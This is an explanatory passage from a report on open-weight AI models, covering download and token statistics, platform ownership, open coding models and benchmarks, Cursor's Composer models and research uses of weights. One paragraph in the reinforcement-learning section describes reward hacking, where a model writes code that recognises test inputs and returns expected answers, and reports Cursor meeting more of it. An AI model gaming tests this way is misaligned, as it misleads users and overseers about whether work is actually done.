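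Tokens are the closest of the three to actual use, since a model has to run to produce them. The usual source is OpenRouter, which offers more than 400 models from over 80 providers, according to Stripe. Longpre and colleagues considered its data but decided against using them, because OpenRouter has a limited selection of users and models and its figures overrepresent models that have no API elsewhere. YipitData, a market-data company, adds that OpenRouter's customers are probably unusually sensitive to price. According to CodeSOTA (2026), the public rankings also name only the nine largest vendors each week, so a vendor in tenth place shows up as zero. A model that reasons at length before answering also has a higher token count than one that gives the same answer briefly.

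OpenRouter's customers also use open models for an unusual mix of tasks. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of the company's traffic. According to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI, roleplay made up 52% of open-model use in the study and programming 15 to 20%. A bank choosing a model for its call centre should not rely much on a popularity ranking based largely on roleplay.

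### Two studies of downloads

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal logs, and four of the nine authors work there. They counted at most one download per user per day, which removes most repeated requests from automatic tests. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 851,000 of 1.88 million models, which account for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total.

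Their main results use a further filter, which counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They added it because old software keeps fetching pre-2023 models that nobody meaningfully uses. The filter also removes old models that people do still use, so it is better for tracking changes in taste than for measuring total use. They credit a derivative's downloads to the base model's developer in some analyses and to the person who uploaded the derivative in others.

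Lambert and Brand studied fewer models over a shorter but more recent period. They tracked about 1,500 language models that well-known developers had released since ChatGPT, excluding image generators and other models that do not write text. By March 2026, people had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times, the American ones 723 million times and the European ones 163 million times. Chinese models had taken the lead only in the summer of 2025.

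Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, and China leads only because of it. Other Chinese models total about 208 million, well behind the United States and behind Meta's Llama alone, which has 476 million. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when all Chinese models together had 70%. Europe's share fell from 58% in January 2024, when Mistral's early models were the usual starting point, to 4% two years later.

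The size of the Chinese lead in downloads is less certain than the lead itself. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from their data up to July 2025 but not from the data they have collected since. The lead grew from 23 million to 428 million downloads in the unfiltered period. Automatic downloads may explain some of that growth, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because Chinese models gained just as clearly in derivative models and token use.

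### China's share of downloads

Published figures for China's share of Hugging Face downloads differ. Longpre and colleagues give 17%, Hugging Face's spring report gives 41%, and The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives 44%. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the American share and the period the 41% covers. Lambert and Brand's totals imply a Chinese share of 56%.

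| Source | China | United States | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 17.1% | 15.8% | August 2024 to August 2025 | models created in the period, one download per user per day |
| Hugging Face | 41% | 36.5% | February 2025 to February 2026 | no filters given |
| The Decoder | 44.2% | 27.9% | 2025 | models in their first year, apparently with repeated downloads |
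| Lambert and Brand | 56% | 36% | November 2023 to March 2026 | about 1,500 language models from known developers |

The 17% and the 44% come from the same research project. The Decoder's table, which uses the project's data, lists 2.7 billion downloads for China, implying about 6.1 billion worldwide in one year. Longpre and colleagues found only 2.2 billion in five years after removing repeats. The larger numbers must therefore include repeated downloads, and their paper warns that its public dashboard uses less precise data than the paper does.

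Repeat downloads matter so much because programs fetch some models more often than others. Models by individuals unaffiliated with a company have 33.8% of downloads in the paper but only 13.9% in The Decoder's table. A hobbyist's image model gets most of its downloads from people, whereas thousands of automated systems may fetch a small Qwen model every day. The Decoder's table may also include the last months of 2025, when Qwen was growing quickly.

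China's 17% share is lowered further because downloads are credited to the account that publishes a model rather than to its developer. The largest single publisher that year, with 16.4% of downloads, was the community account of LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers. The account republishes other developers' models in a convenient format. A download of Qwen from this account counts toward the "international and online" category, which has 23.8% of downloads, instead of China's share.

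Hugging Face does not explain how it reached 41%. China and the United States together account for 77.5% of downloads in its figures but 33% in the paper's, which suggests that Hugging Face also counted repeats. Lambert and Brand's 56% is higher still because their total excludes hobbyists and image models.

All four counts put China ahead. Longpre and colleagues have the best method for measuring how many people choose Chinese models, but their data end just as Qwen began to grow rapidly, and their 17% leaves out Chinese models that others had repackaged. The real share in 2026 was probably well above 17%, but it is hard to say how far above without a newer count that removes repeats.

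### Concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If the largest developer buys the second largest, the index rises to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. A monopoly scores 1, and ten equal competitors score 0.1. Squaring the shares gives the largest developers most of the weight, so a thousand tiny developers hardly affect the result.

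Longpre and colleagues found that the market was most concentrated at the start, in 2021, with an index of about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers. They seem to have swapped these two values. The United States had over 60% of downloads, which alone adds at least 0.36 to the index for countries. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had at most 60%, too little for an index of 0.6 for developers.

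Download concentration fell after late 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion gave thousands of hobbyists a model they could adapt at home. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from 20% to more than half. Concentration rose again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen together reached 14% of downloads, but the market was still very fragmented by this measure. In the year to August 2025, the shares of the ten largest publishers give a concentration index of 0.046, and the remaining publishers, none with more than 2.2%, can add only about 0.01.

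The answer is very different for mainstream language models. In Lambert and Brand's totals, Qwen has 46% of downloads and Llama has 23%, which alone give an index of about 0.27. Both results can be right because open models as a whole vary enormously, while people who want a general-purpose language model mostly choose from a few families.

One widely repeated figure on download concentration appears to be a mistake. Hugging Face's spring report attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats the claim. In the paper by Longpre and colleagues, the 49.6% is for a sample of 2,875 models, which they compiled by combining the top 200 lists from each of 265 weeks.

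### Small models and large ones

Most downloads are of models far smaller than the ones in the news. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports figures from Hugging Face's summer count. Among models whose developers state a size, those with fewer than one billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion have about 1%. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded between January and July, and only one of those 25 was also among the 25 with the most user "likes".

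Many of the small models don't generate text. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns a piece of text into a list of numbers so that a search program can find other texts with a similar meaning. It had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, compared with 2.04 billion in more than two years for all the language models that Lambert and Brand track. A search system may use a model like this every time somebody looks for a document, and the system's owner has little reason to replace the model while it works.

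When such models are excluded, the most popular size in Lambert and Brand's data is seven to nine billion parameters, with a third of downloads. Models under ten billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads and are still small enough to run on a good personal computer.

Average model size can hide how many downloads are of small models. Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of a downloaded model reached 20.8 billion parameters in 2025, while the median was only 406 million. A few downloads of very large models can produce such a gap. If 97 people download a model with 0.4 billion parameters and three people download DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion, the mean is 20.5 billion, even though nearly everyone chose the small model.

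Comparing a large model's downloads with a small one's is therefore rather unfair to the large one. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric compares a model only with others of similar size at the same age:

relative adoption = the model's downloads after t days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model of that size after t days

Among models with one to five billion parameters, the tenth-ranked had about 24,000 downloads after a week. Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000, so it scored about 7. American developers do much better by this metric than in total downloads. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20 after six months, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a model of similar size, scored 19 after two weeks. Z.ai's GLM-5 reached 20 after a month, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 for as long as Lambert and Brand tracked it.

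These scores depend heavily on how much competition there is at each size. Gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, while the runner-up among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters had 6.1 million. Few other developers offered good models of that size. Gpt-oss-120b's score does not mean that it was more popular than the leading small Qwen models, several of which had over 100 million downloads.

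The download figures are especially misleading for start-ups that make only very large models. theCUBE Research reports that Qwen had about two billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, around 55 times as many as Moonshot. That implies roughly 36 million for Moonshot, although its annualised revenue was over $1 billion by August.

### Tokens and money

By January 2026, Chinese models had 72.7% of the OpenRouter tokens in Lambert and Brand's data, up from 2.8% fourteen months earlier. OpenRouter gave them figures for only the ten most used open models each month, so the data excludes closed models. Aubakirova and Midha counted both open and closed models and found that open models had about 30% of tokens in late 2025. If both figures held at the same time, Chinese open models had 0.727 × 30%, or about 22%, of all OpenRouter tokens.

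Their share then grew quickly, to over half of all OpenRouter use by the summer of 2026, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*. DeepSeek's models handled three trillion tokens a day, Tencent's 1.8 trillion, Xiaomi's about 760 billion and Z.ai's about 570 billion. Sacra's figure of 2% for mid-2025 is harder to believe. DeepSeek alone had 75.6% of the tokens of the top ten open models in June 2025. If all Chinese models together had only 2% of use, those ten would have had less than 3%, just half a year before open models reached 30%.

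Companies' positions change much faster on OpenRouter than in downloads, since a customer can switch models without rewriting any code. Meta's share of open-model tokens there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, while Llama remained second in total downloads. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had 27.2% of the tokens a month later, but few downloads. Lambert and Brand write that all the available measures of use are strongly correlated, which seems right for countries but is clearly not true of every company.

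A large share of tokens can also be a small share of spending. Suppose a customer buys half its output tokens from DeepSeek V4, at $0.87 per million, and half from Claude Fable 5, at $50 per million. DeepSeek gets 50% of the tokens but 1.7% of the spending. The gap is smaller in real markets. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue in which closed models have 80% of use and 95% of revenue. Closed models therefore earned almost five times as much per unit of use as open ones (95/80 compared with 5/20).

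The average price of a token (total spending divided by total tokens) falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no developer cuts its prices. YipitData found that it fell about 15% on OpenRouter in the first three months of 2026. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token then fell about 60% by July, while the number of tokens nearly tripled. OpenRouter keeps roughly 5% of what its customers spend, so if that percentage stayed the same, the average price also fell about 60%.

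Asplund's estimates are inconsistent with each other. If the number of tokens tripled and the price fell by 60%, revenue would grow by only 20%. But he also estimates that revenue grew by 29% a month for four months, which would make it 2.8 times as large (1.29⁴). With a 60% fall in price, that would require about seven times as many tokens. If the number of tokens only tripled, the price fell by less than 10%. Tokens were almost certainly getting cheaper on average, but these estimates don't show by how much.

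OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. If its $140 million in annualised revenue is 5% of its customers' spending, they spend about $2.8 billion a year. NDTV Profit's figure for Anthropic and OpenAI together in August was $105 billion, including subscriptions. Even if everything spent on OpenRouter went to open models, that spending would be less than 3% of the two companies' total. People who use ChatGPT or buy directly from Anthropic do not appear in OpenRouter's rankings. Many price-conscious developers who can switch easily have adopted Chinese models, but American companies still dominate the much larger market outside OpenRouter.

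### Who owns the platforms

Both platforms behind these figures found buyers in 2026. Stripe, a payments company, announced on 19 August that it had agreed to buy OpenRouter, according to *OpenRouter to be Acquired by Stripe to Help Businesses Optimize Token Routing* (2026) by Orrick, the law firm that represented OpenRouter. Stripe did not disclose the price, but Payments Dive notes that The New York Times put it at $7.5 billion.

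In early September, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and that the US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of an essential channel for distributing AI.

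Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to everyone. But it also claims to be the largest contributor there, with more than 500 models, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026). A critic quoted in the article expects ownership to give Nvidia a reason to favour its own products over its competitors'. Ownership would certainly put Nvidia in charge of the statistics that compare its models with everyone else's. Stripe has less of a conflict of interest, since it is not known for making models.

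Independent researchers also depend on the platforms' owners being willing to share data. Hugging Face's public download figure covers only the previous 30 days, as Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. Lambert and Brand needed private data from both platforms for the earlier years of their study. If a new owner stopped sharing such data, outsiders could still record the public counts every day, as Lambert and Brand now do, but those counts would not show whether a thousand downloads of a model came from a thousand users or from one program.

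## What have open code models contributed?

Open code models began as autocomplete tools. Current ones work as agents that read a repository (a project's folder of code), edit its files, run its tests and try again when something fails. Their developers have also published training data and practice tasks that other developers reuse, and several companies sell products built on the weights. The best open models come within a point of a leading closed model on one respected public test, but they are still well behind on private tests and on unfamiliar kinds of work.

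### From autocomplete to agents

GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool, launched in 2021 with OpenAI's closed Codex model. OpenAI did not publish the training data, so programmers could not check whether Codex had learned from their code. In 2022 Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started BigCode, a research collaboration to build a similar model in public.

BigCode first assembled The Stack, a dataset of code from GitHub. The original version held 3.1 terabytes of permissively licensed code in 30 programming languages. Programmers could search the dataset for their own repositories and ask BigCode to remove them. This helped only those who heard about the offer, and removals changed later versions of the dataset but not models already trained on earlier ones. A model that reproduces a function from its training data also leaves out the copyright notice that licences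 such as MIT require. BigCode therefore published a tool that searches the training data for a piece of generated code, so users can find the original author.

StarCoder, the model BigCode trained on this data, came out in May 2023. The table compares it with its successors on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises from OpenAI. A model solves an exercise if the function it writes passes the attached tests. The developers reported these scores themselves, for models not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions.

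| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters in billions (largest version) | Tokens of training | HumanEval, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | BigCode | May 2023 | 15.5 | 1 trillion | 34 |
| Code Llama | Meta | August 2023 | 34 | 0.5 trillion on top of Llama 2 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | DeepSeek | November 2023 | 33 | 2 trillion | 56 |
| StarCoder2 | BigCode | February 2024 | 15 | over 4 trillion | 46 |
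| Qwen2.5-Coder | Alibaba | November 2024 | 32 | 5.5 trillion on top of Qwen2.5 | 66 |

Meta built Code Llama by continuing to train a general model that had already learned English and some code, which cost much less than starting from random weights. Alibaba did the same with Qwen2.5-Coder, on eleven times as much data, and claimed that the fine-tuned version matched OpenAI's GPT-4o at coding. BigCode's StarCoder2 scored lower than two older models, but it had half their parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether BigCode's care over licences lowered its scores.

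BigCode's data stayed in use longer than its models. IBM used the cleaned StarCoder data for its Granite code models in 2024, AI2 included code from The Stack in OLMo's training data, and the coding platform Replit trained an autocomplete model on The Stack. DeepSeek collected its own code from GitHub but filtered it with rules borrowed from StarCoder.

Few developers now keep a separate line of code models. Z.ai's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models are general-purpose but trained heavily on programming. Alibaba still makes a specialised model, Qwen3-Coder-Next. CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026) lists it alongside the general-purpose Qwen 3.6, the report's choice for running at home. Mistral has the Devstral series, and Poolside trains its Laguna models mainly for software work. IBM's Granite models are small and aimed at companies that want to know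 what went into them.

### Cleaning the code

Raw code from GitHub is a poor training set because it contains passwords, machine-generated files and many copies of the same libraries. The StarCoder and DeepSeek teams first used a few simple measurements to remove unusual files, such as those with lines averaging over 100 characters or with very few letters. These are usually data or compressed code that no person wrote. The StarCoder team also masked names, email addresses and access keys.

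Removing exact copies is easy, but many copies differ by a comment or a renamed variable. To find these, the software breaks each file into overlapping runs of, say, five tokens and compares the two sets of runs:

similarity = runs found in both files ÷ runs found in either file

If two files have 100 distinct runs each and share 90 of them, they have 110 in total, so their similarity is 90 ÷ 110 = 0.82. BigCode set the limit for StarCoder at 0.7, so its software would keep only one of these files.

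Comparing every pair among millions of files would take too long. The usual solution, MinHash, assigns random numbers to all possible runs of text and records the lowest number in each file. The chance that two files have the same lowest number equals their similarity. Repeating this with a few hundred numberings gives each file a short fingerprint, and the software only compares files whose fingerprints partly match. A model trained on duplicates uses computing power to memorise them. BigCode trained small models with and without this filtering and found that removing near-copies clearly improved the results.

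Code files often use functions defined in other files, but developers had trained earlier models on files in random order. DeepSeek's software worked out which files depended on which and placed each one after the files it needed in the training data, so that DeepSeek-Coder learned to use code from elsewhere in the same project.

### Filling in the middle

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, but a programmer's cursor is usually in the middle of a file, with code on both sides. Researchers at OpenAI published a simple remedy in 2022, and nearly all open code models adopted it. Take this function:

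```python
def average(numbers):
    total = sum(numbers)
    return total / len(numbers)
```

Before training, the software cuts the text at two random points, for example on either side of `sum(numbers)`. It then moves the middle piece to the end and puts a marker in front of each part. The model still only predicts the next token, but when it reaches `sum(numbers)` it has already processed the line that originally came next, which divides `total` by the length of the list.

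BigCode and DeepSeek rearranged about half of their training text in this way and left the rest unchanged, so their models could do both jobs. The method needs no human labelling or change to the model's design, and it remains the basis of autocomplete in code editors.

### Tasks with tests

An agent needs complete tasks to practice on, and its results have to be checked. Software projects already contain the material for both. When a programmer fixes a reported bug, the project's history records the bug report, the code before and after the fix, and often a new test to make sure the bug stays fixed.

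SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton published in 2023, turned 2,294 bug fixes from 12 Python projects into tasks. For each candidate fix, the researchers restored the project to its state before the fix, installed its dependencies, and ran the tests. They kept the fix only if at least one test failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code. The model gets the bug report and the old code, and succeeds if the failing tests now pass and the ones that passed before still do.

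The same method can produce training tasks. SWE-Gym, a public collection from late 2024, has 2,438 of them with working installations. Setting up the installations is the slow part, because old projects depend on old versions of other software. SWE-smith, from 2025, reduced this work by setting up each of 128 projects once and then inserting new bugs into the working code, which yielded 50,000 tasks. SWE-smith then collected about 5,000 successful attempts by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder on them. The resulting model, SWE-agent-LM, solved 40% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks. An academic group could thus build a decent coding agent from Alibaba's weights, a public benchmark and a closed model's answers.

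### Reinforcement learning on tests

An agent trained on another model's successful attempts only learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts, and training reinforces the ones that pass the tests.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by researchers at the American code-editor company Cursor, describes the procedure in detail. The training software picks a task and lets the model attempt it several times, each time in a fresh copy of the project. It scores every attempt, and subtracts the group's average:

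advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of the group

If two of eight attempts pass, and a pass is worth 1, the average is 0.25. Each success has an advantage, or score minus the average, of 0.75, and each failure has one of −0.25. The software shifts the weights to make every token in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less so. When all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Cursor therefore used harder tasks more often as training went on.

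Many developers also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor left this out because it magnifies trivial differences when all attempts are equally correct. Suppose half of them score 1.00 and half 0.99 because of a slight difference in style. The standard deviation is 0.005, so dividing by it turns advantages of ±0.005 into ±1, and the model learns the style preference as strongly as it would learn to fix a bug.

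Cursor found that reinforcement learning raised both a model's average score and its best score over many attempts on tasks kept out of training. This suggests that the model had learned to solve some new tasks. Critics of reinforcement learning suspect that it only makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, in which case the average score should rise but the best of many attempts should stay about the same.

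The reward also has a weakness: a model can pass tests without doing the job, for example by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor ran into more of it when it trained the next version on 25 times as many artificial tasks. Better tests help, but even experienced programmers find it hard to write a test that only a correct program can pass.

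Reinforcement learning tasks are valuable, and large developers rarely publish theirs. Public collections are smaller but have been useful. For example, the research group Agentica trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 tasks from the public collection R2E-Gym and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified to 42% using reinforcement learning alone.

### Why the SWE-bench scores stopped being useful

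By 2025, nearly every developer that released a coding model reported a score on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark takes its tasks from popular public projects, so the original fixes were in many models' training data. The Composer report notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in early 2026, after finding that leading models could reproduce those fixes from memory.

OpenAI also examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these (82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every sound task would score around 84%, and could go higher only by guessing or remembering what the faulty tests required. Scores had also bunched together, with Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 at 73.3% and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 at 74.9%. An open model that scored 74% might have been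 as good as either.

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has longer tasks. Its public part uses projects under licences such as the GPL, in the hope that developers will avoid training on them. But the fixes are still on the internet, so the benchmark depends on developers choosing not to use them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it popular but problematic and uses a newer test, DeepSWE, instead. The paper also points out that developers can raise their scores on any public benchmark, even without leaked answers, by building practice tasks that closely resemble it.

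DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, avoids the first problem. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks across 91 active projects and five programming languages. People wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects. They also hand-wrote the checking programs to test what the code does, so that an unusual but correct solution passes. Every model attempts the whole set four times, without internet access, through the same harness (the program that gives a model its tools and passes back the results). Using one harness matters because a good one can add several points to a score.

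### How open models score now

Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report compares open and closed models on DeepSWE, a test of 113 tasks. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5 solved 70%, and the leading model solved 74%. The two open models trail Fable 5 by about one task, which is too small a gap to show which is better. They trail the leading model by about six tasks, which is also a small gap. Amazon's figures would put the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of them all.

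The open models were also cheaper, though by less than their listed prices suggest. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task. Fable 5 cost $13.41, or 3.4 times as much, but its listed prices are about seven times GLM-5.3's for input and eleven times for output. GLM-5.3 therefore probably used at least twice as many tokens for the same work, unless discounts for repeated input explain the difference.

Other tests show larger gaps. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Tencent gives its own Hy4 a score of 44.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 66.4. A developer has every reason to present its own model well, so the 22-point deficit is believable. Hugging Face's report also includes Terminal-Bench Science, where agents do scientific computing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and GPT-6 Astra 63%, while most of the open models stayed below 10%. (Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better in Amazon's results, but still scored only about half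 as high as Astra.)

Design is partly a matter of taste, so the website Arena shows users two anonymous results and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. CloudRift reports that in July Kimi K3 led the ranking for web pages and other visible parts of software with 1,679, ahead of Fable 5 with 1,631. By late November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), K3 was in 22nd place. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,683 and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,824. On the usual chess formula, a difference of 141 points means that users would prefer Kimi's page about 31% of the time:

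1 ÷ (1 + 10^(141/400)) = 0.31

Kimi's rating barely changed between July and November. Moonshot lost first place because the closed developers released better models.

### Cursor and its Composer models

Cursor is the best-documented case of a company selling a coding product built on another developer's open weights. Its editor first relied on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell coding tools. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) argues that relying on them left Cursor with little control over its prices. On 19 March 2026, Cursor launched its own model, Composer 2, at $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6.

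Cursor did not mention that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Outsiders worked this out within days, and co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the omission was "a miss". It was awkward because K2.5's licence, like K2's, requires high-earning products to display the model's name, and Cursor's reported revenue of more than $2 billion a year was far above the threshold. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks, which hosted the model.

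Cursor chose Moonshot's K2.5 after testing how well several base models predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, and how much they would cost to run. It then continued training the model on a large mix of data, mostly code, first in passages of 32,000 tokens and later of 256,000. After a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks, it began reinforcement learning inside a copy of its own product, with the same tools that customers' agents use. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that about a quarter of the total computing had gone into the base model. If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much computing as Moonshot had.

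The training software rewarded correct code, but it also penalised the model for unnecessary length, most steeply on easy tasks, and for annoying habits such as writing a to-do list and then ignoring it. Cursor's researchers had to add rewards as new habits appeared, such as when the model began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments. They also trained it to summarise its own work when a job involved more text than it could hold at once.

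Cursor tested the results on CursorBench, a private benchmark it made from its engineers' real requests. The requests are short and vague, with a median of 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines. Tasks in the public SWE-bench sets have descriptions several times longer and solutions of seven to ten lines. The table gives scores from the Composer report. Cursor measured all of them except Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from the public leaderboard.

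| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 gained 25 points over its base model, K2.5, on CursorBench and about nine on SWE-bench Multilingual. The nine-point gain may be overstated, since Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for K2.5 on that test, almost the same as Composer 2's. The extra training seems to have helped most with the kind of work Cursor's customers do in its software, which is a reasonable use of a product company's computing budget. However, CursorBench favours a model trained in Cursor's harness by the people who wrote the test.

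Independent evidence is stronger for the next version, Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on the same Kimi weights and released in May. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor's own training now accounted for 85% of the computing. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. With enough further training, an open base model can therefore support a product that competes with the best closed ones.

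Cursor may not keep using Kimi. By May it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, which completed its purchase of the company in August. In November, Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that Cursor had told two congressional committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. In their own report, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) complain that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model until nobody can tell where it came from. Composer 2 fit that description for a day or two, but Cursor's later openness makes it one of the easier cases to trace.

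### Are open models good enough for most coding?

The claim is probably true for small, clearly described changes to ordinary projects that already have tests, which make up a lot of everyday programming. DeepSWE's tasks are harder, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did as well on them as Fable 5 for less money. Cloutier and colleagues, who are not advocates of open models, agree that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the jobs that made Anthropic's coding products successful.

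They still use Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their combination of benchmarks. They say this is because Anthropic has built better products around its model and because benchmarks only partly reflect real work.

Private tests support the second reason. In Cursor's table, Kimi K2.5 is 11 points behind Opus 4.6 on both public benchmarks but 22 points behind on CursorBench. The contrast is sharper for Amazon's Ergo, which beat Opus 5.5 by three points on DeepSWE but lost to it by 20 on Amazon's private test. Perhaps the open developers train more narrowly for public tests, or closed models are better at interpreting vague requests. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and in either case a company that chose an open model by its public ranking would get worse results than it expected.

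Open models seem to have less trouble with long tasks than with unfamiliar ones. In June, *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* ranked the model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) second only to Claude Opus 4.8 across three benchmarks of tasks lasting several hours. One of them, PostTrainBench, asks an agent to fine-tune four language models and measures how good they become. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports scores of 34.3% for GLM-5.2, 34.1% for Opus 4.8 and 30.7% for Fable 5. But fine-tuning has thousands of published examples, and the agent can check its score as it works. Most open models failed more than 90% of the tasks in scientific computing, where there are fewer examples.

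Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a harder test of long coding work, revised in September. It has 34 tasks of up to 20 hours each, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language. GLM-5.2's result is from before this revision.

Mozilla overstates the evidence when it says that either an open or a closed model "does the job" on tasks under eight hours. It relies on measurements by METR, a research organisation, of the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the hours a skilled person would need. Mozilla puts this at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimates that closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones. That implies about seven hours for an open model, which would fail half of its seven-hour tasks and more than half of its eight-hour ones.

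Failures also matter more than the price of tokens. Suppose a company saves $9.42 per task, the difference in cost between GLM-5.3 and Fable 5 on DeepSWE, but the cheaper model fails 20 more tasks in every hundred, about the gap on Amazon's private test. The company saves $942 per hundred tasks, or $47 for each extra failure. If a programmer's time costs $100 an hour, the open model is cheaper only if the programmer finds and repairs each extra failure in under 28 minutes on average.

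## What can researchers do with open models that closed ones do not allow?

Anyone who has a model's weights can look inside it while it runs, change it, and repeat an experiment on the same model years later. Closed models allow very little of this. To find out why a model behaves as it does, a researcher usually also needs the training data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Only a few developers publish all of these, and their models are far less capable than the best open-weight ones.

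### What the weights allow

As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher who runs the model can record them and look for patterns. To find out how a model represents flattery, for example, one can feed it flattering answers and blunt ones and subtract the averages:

direction = average activation on flattering text − average activation on blunt text

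If adding a direction to a model's activations makes its next answer more flattering, the model probably uses that direction. Commercial APIs return text and don't expose activations, so outsiders cannot run this test on a closed model. Most closed developers also show a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text.

Access to the weights also lets researchers fine-tune a model in any way they like, and the weights stay the same. *How Language Models Learn Taste*, a 2026 study of why models recommend some brands over others, was limited by changes to a closed model. Ai2 had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge answers for its Tulu 3 training data, and the study compared the judge's favourite brands with those of the trained model. But the researchers queried a newer release of GPT-4o than the one that had done the judging, so they could only approximate the judge's taste.

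The same weights can behave differently on different hosts, because hosts run them with different software. *Latest open artifacts (#16)* (Lambert and Brand, 2025) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking did much worse on a long business simulation when run through another company's servers than through Moonshot's own. A careful replication therefore has to use the same software and the same number of bits per weight, as well as the same model.

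### What also needs the data and checkpoints

If a model does suspiciously well on a maths test, a researcher who has only its weights can give it the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 could do this with questions from a popular test, which suggests it had memorised them. A researcher who also has the training data can search it for the questions.

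Published data also let researchers test the methods people use to make guesses about closed models. Membership inference methods, for example, use a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. Researchers can measure how often these methods are right only if they know what the training data contained, so *OLMo-Detect* (2026) built its benchmark from the public data of Ai2's OLMo 2.

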